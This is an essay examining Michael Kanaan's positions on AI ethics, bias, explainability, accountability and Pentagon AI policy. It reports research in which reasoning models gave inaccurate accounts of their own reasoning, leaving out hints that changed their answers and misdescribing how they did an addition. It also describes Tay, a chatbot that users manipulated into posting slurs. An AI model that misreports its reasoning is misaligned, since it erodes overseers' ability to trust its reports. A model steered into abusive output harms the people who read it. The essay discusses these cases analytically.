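# Michael Kanaan on AI ethics, democratic values and responsible use

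## Who Michael Kanaan is and the democratic standard he sets for AI

Michael Kanaan is a US Air Force officer who wrote *T-Minus AI* (2020), a popular book on artificial intelligence and world power. He holds that people should use AI only in ways that respect human dignity, and only for purposes that fit democratic ideals, liberties and laws. He sees the danger in how people choose to use machines, and gives little weight to the idea of machines with evil intentions of their own.

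### Career, book and definition of AI

Kanaan graduated from the Air Force Academy and began in 2011 as an intelligence officer, on a mission that flew sensors over the Middle East to find explosives. In 2015 and 2016 he headed target development for the US-led campaign against the Islamic State. He then co-chaired the Air Force's AI team at the Pentagon and helped write the service's AI strategy. Some biographies call him the Air Force's first chairperson for AI. He later became director of operations at the AI Accelerator, a partnership between the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that began in earnest in January 2020. By April 2024 he was a major and deputy chief information officer at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Downtown Publications' *Michael Kanaan* (2024).

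His book came out on 25 August 2020. A review on the military website Grounded Curiosity describes its three parts: a history from early humans to the first computers, an explanation of neural networks and modern computing, and a comparison of national policies that contrasts China and Russia with the United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Canada. Kanaan has said he wanted the book to be neither utopian nor dystopian.

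Most of his interviews on ethics date from around the same time. Accenture Federal Services' *Exploring AI in Government* is from 2019, and OODA Loop's *Michael Kanaan, Author of T-Minus AI Discusses Artificial Intelligence and Global Power* followed on 11 September 2020. He spoke to the host of 12 Geniuses late that year for *The Future of Artificial Intelligence with Michael Kanaan* and was a guest on the podcast Pondering AI in 2021. In July 2024 he addressed the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon.

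Kanaan dislikes the common definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. He told Pondering AI that what counts as AI under that definition keeps changing, since an abacus, a pocket calculator and a spreadsheet would each have qualified once. He instead defines AI systems as ones that "analyze data and formulate predictions without any overall guidance from us". This describes machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions without a programmer writing each rule. But "without any overall guidance" is too strong, because people still choose the data, the goal and the setting, and Kanaan's ethics depends on them doing so.

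### The standard and the argument for it

Kanaan said in the same interview that he wrote the book to provoke a common call for people to use AI only in ways consistent with fundamental human dignities, and "only for purposes consistent with democratic ideals, liberties, and laws". The first condition is about means and the second is about ends, so a use can meet one condition but not the other. For example, police searching for a fugitive have a lawful purpose, but they could pursue it by scanning and storing the face of everyone in a city.

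A use of AI can also meet one part of the second condition and fail another. It may be legal and still infringe a liberty, especially where the law is older than the technology. Kanaan does not say which should take priority in that case, but his wording suggests that legality alone is not enough, since he lists ideals, liberties and dignity as well as laws.

Kanaan has held steadily to this commitment. In 2019 he told Accenture Federal Services that the last of the Air Force's five AI principles was an open conversation about ethical, moral and legal uses, and he described human dignity as part of what the service offers. In 2024 he told Downtown Publications that his greatest passion was to see AI flourish in line with democratic values.

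Kanaan gives the reasoning behind this standard in several interviews. It begins with dual use, the idea that one technique can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. His usual example is the deepfake, a fabricated but realistic image or video. He told 12 Geniuses that the techniques that produce deepfakes are also the best detectors of breast cancer in mammograms. This is a little loose, because a deepfake system generates pictures and a screening system classifies them, but both rely on deep neural networks trained on images, and a ban on the shared methods would affect both. He also pointed to learning algorithms that researchers developed in public on StarCraft II and Dota, which he described as war games.

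Dual use is an old problem, but Kanaan claims that access has changed. Few people could watch the first nuclear chain reaction or get hold of fissile material, whereas anyone can download an algorithm. He still wants research to stay free, because science has to "do its own thing", and he wants governments to regulate how AI is used.

That division is harder to maintain in software than he suggests. When researchers publish a working model with its code, they hand over the capability, and any regulation of its use comes afterwards. Kanaan told 12 Geniuses that public development advances harmful applications along with good ones, and he asked, without answering, whether anyone should control the war-game research. In the same conversation he praised OpenAI for its slow, phased release of the language model GPT-3, so he does accept some restraint at the point of release, before use.

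He is also selective about new rules. In 2021 he said regulating AI would mean "carving out some new square holes" instead of forcing it into old categories. In the transcript of the Defense Innovation Board's *Summer Board Meeting Agenda* (2024), he warned against a human bias towards "more change, more policy". His examples were calls for entirely new cyber-risk frameworks and a complete overhaul of the rules of engagement in war. He blamed these calls on science fiction and overestimates of what AI can do. The two remarks are compatible if he thinks civilian uses need new law while the existing law of war still covers military ones, but he has not said so explicitly.

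Kanaan told Pondering AI that governments serve the people of the nation, whereas companies have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, to narrower groups. He praised companies that do good and mainly asked for more conversation between governments and companies. He went further in a talk on the Air Force strategy that MeriTalk covered, saying that if the United States did not lead in AI, regimes with conflicting intentions would. He also named leadership in ethics, morality and safety as one of the aims of the MIT partnership. Together, these remarks amount to an argument that a representative government should have the technology and lead the debate about its proper use. Accountability to citizens does give a government a better claim to decide than a company has, but the argument also depends on the government deciding well, which is a separate question.

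Last, democracies have to act together. In 2020, Kanaan counted fewer than 30 of 195 countries with a specific AI strategy or initiative, and fewer than ten international agreements on AI, according to a review of the book in the trade publication GCN. He wanted democracies to secure their citizens' rights and to protect them "from all contrary uses, whether domestic or foreign". Because this includes domestic uses, the standard applies to a democracy's own government as well as to its rivals.

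Governments have since negotiated the sort of agreement he was asking for. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. Parties commit to keeping their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention excludes national defence, so it does not cover the uses of AI closest to Kanaan's own work.

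### Chinese surveillance exports

Kanaan's main example of a government that fails the standard is China's. He is careful to blame the Chinese Communist Party and not Chinese citizens. He told 12 Geniuses that Chinese companies supply surveillance technology to 63 countries, that 36 of these have joined the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas infrastructure investment programme), and that the sales pitches come with loans. He worries that the equipment spreads digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its population. He hoped that democracies could hold repressive technology to around 20 percent of the world market instead of 60 percent, though he gave no source for either figure.

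The export numbers almost certainly come from Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a working paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Kanaan did not name the paper in the interview, but both numbers match, and some of his phrases are nearly identical to Feldstein's. Feldstein searched news articles, company documents and other public material, mostly from 2017 to 2019, for signs of AI surveillance in 176 countries and found it in at least 75.

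Kanaan left out what Feldstein found about democracies. US firms supplied AI surveillance technology to 32 countries, and 51 percent of advanced democracies used such systems, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Some had bought from the companies Kanaan names. The French port of Marseille began a surveillance project with the Chinese firm ZTE in 2016, with nearly a thousand cameras, and Huawei gave the town of Valenciennes a showcase system the following year.

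Feldstein's findings do not show that democracies watch their citizens more, because he recorded only whether a country had the technology, not how much it used it or whether the use was lawful. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the comparison obscured how much heavier surveillance is in China than in Western democracies. It also found errors in the lists of key companies. Feldstein revised some portions in response. He had already written that autocratic governments are more prone to abuse these systems, and that the quality of a country's governance matters most. This mostly helps Kanaan, whose claim was always about how the technology is used, though it means that one cannot identify repressive governments by which ones have the technology.

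### Are democratic values definite enough?

Kanaan raised this difficulty himself. He told Pondering AI, when describing how he wrote the book, that an author who appeals to dignity and democracy has to face the questions "whose biases? Whose view of the world?" He meant his own biases, which he said he had tried to expose and undo, but the question applies equally to a general, a regulator or a company that invokes the standard. Later in the conversation he said he wished he could point to a system and say that it defends human dignity. "That's too hard to solidify," he said, and turned to qualities that are easier to check, such as whether the data represent the people a system affects.

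Some cases are still easy to judge. The Chinese government's use of computer vision against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, violates dignity and liberty however those words are defined. Marseille's cameras are harder to judge because both sides can appeal to democratic values. A supporter can say that elected officials chose the cameras to reduce crime, and an opponent can say that a free people should be able to walk through a city without the police recording them. The towers on the US–Mexico border that use AI to tell people from wildlife raise the same kind of disagreement.

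Feldstein asked whether the American border systems meet a standard of necessity and proportionality. Under this test from human-rights law, the government must need the measure for a legitimate aim, and the intrusion must be no greater than the aim warrants. People will disagree about whether a system passes, but they at least know what they have to show. Kanaan's standard has no such test. It is useful for ruling out the worst uses and identifying what to debate about the rest, but it won't settle a dispute between two people who both accept it.

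### Do elected governments keep to them?

The record is mixed. Feldstein cites a 2016 investigation which revealed that Baltimore police had secretly carried out daily aerial surveillance of the city's residents. The same force used facial recognition to monitor and arrest protesters. This happened under elected leaders, and it is the domestic misuse that Kanaan's book warns against.

A government can also endorse democratic values for AI and then fail to hire the people needed to uphold them. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 that office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions. Three people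 cannot check much in an organisation the size of the Pentagon, though the vacancies do not prove that anyone misused a system.

Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?*, an essay from a law and policy forum, attacks the wider case for arming democracies with AI. According to the essay, that case assumes that AI will be decisive in war, that it will make war more ethical, and that its threat to one's own democracy is easy to contain. Events have overtaken part of the first objection. The essay said that militaries had not yet widely adopted machine learning for fighting, whereas CNAS's *Project Maven* (2026), an event notice from a Washington think tank, describes AI systems helping to identify and prioritise thousands of targets in US strikes on Iran. (Whether AI decides wars is still a separate question.)

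The third objection is the most damaging to Kanaan's position. The essay criticizes governments for their reluctance to tell the public how they use AI in war, and argues that unpredictable systems make it harder to hold a military to account. Kanaan prefers governments to companies because governments answer to citizens, but citizens cannot demand answers about a system they have never heard of. The essay adds that democratic decision-making is slow by design, while the race with China rewards speed. Kanaan felt that pressure too. In his 2024 remarks, he told the Defense Innovation Board to think about what the Pentagon loses by not accepting trade-offs.

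In Kanaan's defence, the GAO works for Congress, and it published the staffing figures. An investigation exposed the Baltimore flights, and civil-liberties lawyers condemned them. A closed autocracy has few equivalents to these checks. So I would use a weaker premise than Kanaan's argument needs. Elected governments do violate their own values, sometimes in secret, but outsiders have a better chance of finding out and forcing a change than they would in a closed autocracy.

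### Should companies supply such governments?

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over this question in public. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on 15 February that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*.

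Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to grant full access, according to DW. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats contradictory because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Amodei refused the demand. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that on the day of the deadline, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk and barred Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic vowed to sue.

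The Pentagon objected to letting a company decide how the military uses AI. Breaking Defense quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the Pentagon had "no interest" in using AI for either of the two purposes, but "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. He added that the restrictions could jeopardise operations and put troops at risk. This is close to Kanaan's own reasoning. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier could veto the missions it disliked, private firms would be making part of a country's defence policy.

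Anthropic said it supported lawful national-security work apart from the two exceptions, and that autonomous weapons needed guardrails that did not yet exist. It did not claim a right to run military operations. Kanaan's standard also gives Anthropic's position some support. Mass surveillance of a country's own citizens is a clear example of a "domestic" contrary use, and "all lawful purposes" covers only the laws in his "ideals, liberties, and laws". Five years before the dispute, he also told Pondering AI that developers cannot absolve themselves by saying someone else used their system for a purpose other than the one they built it for. If a company remains responsible for later misuse, it has a reason to set terms before it sells.

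The Pentagon's response is harder to defend than its demand. AP said the designation applied a law meant for foreign threats to a US company, which it described as unprecedented. In *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said the correct response was to cancel the contract and walk away. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the Pentagon seemed to want to destroy the company's entire business, and called that "beyond the pale". A government may choose another supplier, but punishing a firm for declining to sell on its terms is hard to reconcile with the liberties that are supposed to make that government a worthy customer.

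Kanaan's argument therefore supports supplying AI to a democratic government in general, but it does not show that suppliers must do so for every lawful use. It also does not settle who should decide when the supplier and the government disagree about a use. Congress could decide by legislating limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That would fit his preference for regulating use, and it would leave the decision with people whom citizens can vote out.

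## Bias, transparency and who answers for mistakes

Since nobody can easily check software for human dignity, Kanaan starts with the data. He told Pondering AI that data is to a machine what experience is to a person, and that it forms the machine's view of the world. On 12 Geniuses he said that a person missing from the data is "an anomaly" whom the system will not serve. He had made a related point in a June 2019 speech, covered in DSIAC's *The Air Force’s Five Principles to Advance Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Referring to the old riddle about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, he said the question for this century is whether "something was there to measure it".

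The comparison with experience has a limit. A person who moves abroad soon notices that old habits no longer fit, but a face-matching system does not detect that its training data included few faces like the one in front of the camera unless its builders add a check for that.

### Tay and Amazon's hiring tool

Kanaan's longest example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 to imitate the speech of a 19-year-old American woman. Users sent it racial and sexual slurs, and within hours it was posting its own. Microsoft shut it down within a day. Kanaan told 12 Geniuses that Tay was "just a mirror on exactly who we were", and he called AI a canary in the coal mine for the same reason. He also listed the episode among the things the field was getting right, because it made people talk about the data behind their systems.

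"Exactly who we were" is an overstatement. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users, and some of Tay's worst posts were users' own words, which they had told it to repeat. Tay therefore reflected the users who tried hardest to corrupt it rather than the public, which makes it a good example of unrepresentative data.

Amazon's hiring tool fits his argument better, though he gave it only a clause. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers removed those terms but could not be sure the tool would not find others, and Amazon dropped the project. (Kanaan said the company changed its hiring practices, which is not quite the same thing.)

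This is why Kanaan thinks such failures reveal human bias as well as technical faults. A preference for men is hard to prove from one recruiter's decision about one candidate. Once software had turned thousands of past decisions into a scoring rule, engineers could find the preference, but only by testing the rule. If Amazon had relied on the tool without testing it, it would have applied the old bias to every new applicant.

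### The two-axis test

Kanaan suggests plotting real AI systems on a graph. The vertical axis is the breadth of a system's data, or its "world view", and the horizontal axis is the number of people or groups it affects. He then suggests asking whether each system's "world view" is fair to those people.

Kanaan's first example was Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. He would call it unfair if its makers had trained it only on white men from the American South, or only on people in northern California, because a very widely used product would then rely on narrow data. His second example was a local police department's computer-vision system. He wanted to know whether its data reflected the people of that community or only those with photographs of themselves online, who are probably a smaller group.

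The graph is a good way to start a conversation, which is all he claimed for it, although he thought regulation might follow. But it leaves out how much harm an error does. Alexa reaches far more people than one town's police cameras, but a wrongful arrest is much more serious than a misheard song request. A third axis for severity would place the police system correctly.

An invented example shows what the test can detect. Police cameras compare 1,000 passers-by with a watchlist, and none of them is on it. The system wrongly matches 1 percent of the 700 people in Group A and 5 percent of the 300 people in Group B.

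- Group A: 700 × 0.01 = 7 false matches
- Group B: 300 × 0.05 = 15 false matches
- Group B's share of the errors: 15 ÷ 22 = 68 percent

Thirty percent of the people bear 68 percent of the errors. A buyer who saw only the overall error rate, which is just 2.2 percent, would miss the problem.

Gaps in real systems can be wider. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the face-search software in the UK's national police database. At a lower match setting, the software wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates then reported that police chiefs had earlier ordered a stricter setting that reduced the bias, but reversed the order after forces complained of losing leads.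 The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Kanaan's question would have told the police nothing new, because they already knew about the bias but were unwilling to accept fewer matches.

Suppose the builders in the invented example fix the problem, and the false match rate falls to 1 percent for both groups. Group B now accounts for 3 of the 10 false matches, in line with its share of the crowd. A government can still fill the watchlist with dissidents, and the improved system will find them more reliably in both groups. Better data on Uyghur faces would make the Chinese government's surveillance of Uyghurs more accurate and more oppressive.

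Representativeness, meaning how well the data reflects the people a system affects, can also mislead when the past was unfair. Amazon's résumés seem to have accurately recorded who had applied. More accurate data would not have helped, because the company wanted to find good engineers and the résumés mostly showed what its past applicants looked like. Kanaan's test is therefore a necessary check on many systems, but ruling out bad purposes also requires his democratic standard, and someone has to ask what the data should represent.

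### Openness about what the institution does

Transparency can mean that an institution is open about which systems it uses and who runs them, or that someone can explain a particular output. Kanaan supports openness but is sceptical about explanations.

His support for openness goes back to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), which set out five principles:

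1. Lower the technological barriers to using AI.
2. Treat data as a strategic asset.
3. Widen access to AI tools.
4. Recruit and train the workforce.
5. Increase transparency and cooperation with international, government, industry and academic partners.

These are mainly principles for adopting AI. The second includes a call for "vast and diverse" representative data. The fifth includes the open conversation about ethics that Kanaan stressed, but it is also about winning over partners outside the usual defence industry. The service kept the annex's appendix, with its priorities and prototypes, under a separate designation. Kanaan gave the fifth principle a more ethical reading in December 2019. According to MeriTalk, he used biased decision-making as his example and said that organisations work towards solutions by bringing such problems into the open.

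The Pentagon has become less open about who runs its AI work. Kanaan worked in its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2024. In November 2026 that office had a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, and a redesigned website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the site now listed only two officials. Spokespeople would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". Kong is right, because nobody can hold an official responsible without knowing who it is.

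### The case against "explainability"

Explainability is the degree to which people can account for a system's output in terms they understand. Kanaan told Pondering AI that he dislikes the word, and he expected criticism for saying so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is the most complex neural network of all. It has its own biases, and people cannot trace their judgments back through it.
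2. If someone asked his host how she knew that the object in front of her was a microphone, she would eventually say that she had seen many microphones and many things that were not microphones.
3. An AI system that could talk would say much the same, because it also learned from examples.
4. The demand for an explanation therefore treats the machine as a person, and the answer tells us little.

The argument works quite well for recognising objects but badly for decisions about people. Someone refused a loan wants to know whether the bank used the wrong income or counted a debt she has already paid, not how neurons or their artificial counterparts produce a judgment. The brains of judges and loan officers are opaque too, but the law still makes them give reasons so that other people can find errors and challenge them. Explaining a machine's decision also does not have to imply that the machine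 resembles a person, since engineers explain why bridges fall.

European law has moved towards this view. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision with serious effects on someone. That right has little practical effect for now. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act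 also excludes military uses.

Research on language models gives Kanaan some support. A model can now answer his microphone question in fluent prose, but the answer may not describe what the model did. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39 percent. In other work that year, Anthropic traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

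These findings undermine a system's own account of itself, but they do not show that every explanation is useless. A bank can rerun an application with a corrected income and see whether the decision changes. That test does not rely on the model's account of itself, and it gives the applicant a result to argue about that someone else can repeat.

The accelerator Kanaan helped to run also pursued explainable AI. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes the project, with case studies in flight planning, medical images and cyber security. Part of the project's purpose is to detect when AI fails and to find spurious correlations in data. Kanaan overlooks this use for explanations, since an engineer may want one to repair the system. In 2022 Lauren Knausenberger, then the Air Force's chief information officer, compared the work to making pupils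 show their working in maths class, MeriTalk reported. Another Air Force official, named Chapa, has since come closer to Kanaan's position, saying that the mathematics of deep networks has outgrown human capacity, which leaves an "inherent explainability problem". In its account of that event, MeriTalk stressed building trust through leadership and risk management, not through technical transparency alone.

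### Due diligence and liability

In place of explainability, Kanaan gives executives a question to prepare for: when a system makes a mistake or wrongs someone, what due diligence did you perform? He means the checks an organisation can show it made before and during the system's use. He told Pondering AI that many companies could hardly answer the question, even though they tell investors every quarter that they are adding AI to everything.

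The checks have to cover the whole life of the system. Kanaan's list runs from choosing partner companies and requesting bids, through data collection and testing, to repeated operational use and the policies that govern it. A legal review just before release is not enough. At a defence technology conference, he gave an example from the early stages. ExecutiveGov's *Michael Kanaan on Air Force’s Need for High-Quality AI Training Data* reports that he advised buyers to set policies in their contracts for the words "training" and "quality data". Without them, a buyer will struggle to complain later that the data was poor.

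Kanaan is too generous about what counts as a check. He said that an email asking whether the data was representative would be "a huge deal" because it signals thoughtfulness. The email would show that someone thought of the problem, but if nobody then ran a test, it would also show that the company knew about the risk and released the system anyway, which would hurt the company in court.

He sees liability as a deterrent. Compensation pays for one mistake but does not repair the process that caused it, so he expects damages large enough to compel a company never to repeat it. In another invented example, proper checks cost a company $2 million, and skipping them creates a 10 percent chance of losing a lawsuit. On purely financial grounds, the checks are worth buying only if the damages would exceed $20 million. If half the victims never learn that software was involved, the chance of losing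 a lawsuit falls to 5 percent, and the damages would have to exceed $40 million. So his deterrent depends on openness about the use of software, and often on some form of explanation, because a victim who cannot show what went wrong will have trouble winning.

Lawsuits can change practice. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a shoplifter. The city settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. The changes to police procedure probably matter more than the money. But lawsuits can do little about the military operations closest to Kanaan's career, because US law bars damages claims against the government over combat in wartime and over injuries suffered abroad. Auditors and Congress, rather than the courts, have to hold the military accountable for how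 it uses AI in those operations.

Auditors have asked Pentagon offices something like Kanaan's question, and several would have had a poor answer for him. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the GAO surveyed ten defence organisations in the summer of 2025 about one AI project each. Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's tenets for responsible AI. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. All ten had taken at least one step towards proper governance. The GAO cautioned that these ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026.

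### Do the Pentagon's ethical principles still stand?

The qualities that Kanaan prefers to explainability closely match the five principles that the Defense Innovation Board proposed in 2019 and the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, a year before his interview. He listed his versions in the same order.

| Kanaan's word | Pentagon principle | What the Pentagon committed to |
|---|---|---|
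| Responsibility | Responsible | Staff use judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI |
| Equitability | Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceability | Traceable | Staff understand the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation |
| Reliability | Reliable | Well-defined uses, with tested safety, security and effectiveness |
| Controllability | Governable | The ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off |

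Kanaan then added two more, fairness and representativeness, and said he thinks about those most. The Pentagon's wording is narrower. The board chose "equitable" over "fair" partly because the military does not want its fights to be fair. The Pentagon also commits to minimising bias, which is weaker than requiring that the data reflect the people affected. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system was built, tested and used, serves some of the purposes that others expect explainability to serve. The Department of Defense's definition requires staff to understand the technology and its methods well enough to audit them.

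The five principles formally remain in force. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, still defines Responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing them. The auditors found no repeal but described a change of direction. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, Hegseth put his new definition of responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He called for models without ideological "tuning" and without suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and he ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo, which does not mention the five principles.

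Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethics among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to remove. This slightly overstates his text, which puts responsible AI in a separate section. But his list of blockers includes testing and certification policies that slow fielding, and it is hard to show that a system is reliable without testing it. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

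The meaning of bias has also shifted. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI to support Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A supplier's chatbot could pass any test of political neutrality while its face-matching system made far more errors on Black women than on white men. Asking who is in the data, as Kanaan does, would reveal the face-matching problem, which a neutrality test would miss.

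Kanaan's own service has moved furthest. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared a new AI strategy for release in April with three guiding principles: models usable for any lawful purpose, speed and adaptability, and sound data with secure systems. The strategy does not mention the five ethical principles, but it lists awareness of unintended bias among the skills the department's AI workforce needs. The department's data and AI board is to shift from risk management to "aggressive barrier removal".

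Much of the work of putting the principles into practice is unfinished. Oliverio reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were incomplete in April 2026, and that the council meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department has agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. The principles are policy, not law, and Hegseth's memo created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Congress could protect the principles by writing them into law.

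## What machines should do and what people should decide

Kanaan wants machines to collect and sort information, and people to make the decisions and carry them out. He explains this division with the OODA loop, Air Force officer John Boyd's four-step model of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act). A fighter pilot observes another aircraft, works out what it is and what it will probably do, decides on a manoeuvre and flies it. The manoeuvre changes the situation, so the loop starts again. Whoever completes the loop faster can act before the opponent has caught up.

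Kanaan told 12 Geniuses that machines can speed up observing and orienting, leaving people to decide and act "because that's what we're good at". In 2019, he had told Accenture Federal Services that AI should suggest new strategies, not make decisions, and that people should then ask whether the pattern it found makes sense.

Not all of Kanaan's everyday examples fit this division. He told Pondering AI that face recognition on phones, fraud alerts from banks and Gmail's suggested sentence endings all help people to observe and orient. Gmail's suggestions fit, because the writer can ignore them. But a phone that recognises its owner also unlocks itself, so it decides and acts as well. Few people object, because the owner chose that rule in advance and can type a passcode instead.

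### Tasks, jobs and suitable problems

Kanaan also distinguishes tasks, which automation performs, from jobs, which AI informs. For a young lawyer, searching ten million pages for a precedent is a task, and working out how to argue the case is part of the job. He thinks employers treat too many tasks as whole jobs. The distinction is not strict, since he accepts that learning systems can also automate actions.

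It does not guarantee anyone's job either, because a job can disappear once a machine does enough of its tasks. In 2019 Kanaan said, "We are not replacing people." By late 2020 he was describing how TurboTax had displaced people who prepared simple tax returns, and asking what society owed them.

Kanaan gives three conditions for choosing where to use AI: a high volume of data, a need for quick decisions, and many accurate examples of what the organisation does. He said in 2021 that most organisations don't meet the third condition, and that without those examples AI is "wholly ineffective" in business. General-purpose language models have weakened that claim because they can draft a report from written instructions, but an organisation still needs good examples to judge the drafts.

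Kanaan advises organisations to begin with their best experts and automate the parts of the work that those experts don't need to do themselves. The accelerator he helped to run still supports projects of this kind. *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central* (Leonard, 2026) describes a tool for military cyber teams, whose planning takes three to four months. About 75 percent of that work is analysing requirements, writing reports and giving briefings. The tool drafts the plans and reports, and an operator edits them and accepts or rejects each proposed change.

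### The hyperspectral mission

Kanaan's interest in AI began with the mission he joined in 2011. The human eye sees in three colour bands, but the team's hyperspectral sensor recorded hundreds. Materials reflect sunlight differently across those bands, so analysts could identify explosives they could not have spotted by eye. Each scan produced a "data cube", with two dimensions for position on the ground and a third for wavelength.

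The aircraft flew over the Middle East in daylight, and the team sent the data by satellite to Ohio, where it was night. Kanaan told 12 Geniuses that only about 16 people flew the plane, moved the camera and did the analysis. When they found something, they had to warn troops at once, because a convoy was sometimes seconds or minutes away.

Kanaan says the mission removed 37 tonnes of weaponised explosive material from the battlefield and was recognised for saving 2,500 lives. He gave no source for either figure, and any count of lives saved depends on a guess about how many people the bombs would have killed. The team did not use machine learning, so these results are not evidence for AI.

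He nevertheless called the mission a perfect AI problem. There was a lot of data to search, and the work was urgent. Software could have searched each cube first and shown analysts the most suspicious places. Under his division of work between machines and people, an analyst would still have checked those places and issued the warning, and the convoy's commander would have decided whether to stop.

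Suppose, as an invented example, that a scan covers a million patches of ground, five of which contain explosives. The software finds four of the five and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless patches, or about 1,000. Analysts then check roughly 1,004 patches instead of a million, and they can dismiss the false alarms. But they can't correct the software's failure to flag the fifth patch, because they never see it.

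### Choosing what people see

That fifth bomb is the main difficulty for Kanaan's division of work between machines and people. Someone who works from a filtered list can decide only about what is on it. Kanaan acknowledges this problem on social media, where algorithms choose news according to what a person already likes. He said that if people don't check whether their feeds are representative, "we're not making smart choices" when deciding and acting. He joked that everyone on LinkedIn seems to talk about AI, but only because that is all the algorithms show him.

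Kanaan treats this as a reason to be careful, but the problem is more basic because he gives the machine the job of orientation, the step Boyd considered most important. Boyd argued in his 1987 briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control* that orientation shapes how people observe, decide and act.

People may also accept an error that is right in front of them. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT available. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half of them, chosen at random, received advice without errors, and the other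 half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent and the second 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

No group worked without AI, so the experiment measures how much bad advice lowered doctors' scores but does not show whether AI helps doctors overall. The result still matters for Kanaan's advice to begin with experts, because the errors lowered the scores of trained professionals who had about 12 minutes per case, far longer than his analysts sometimes had.

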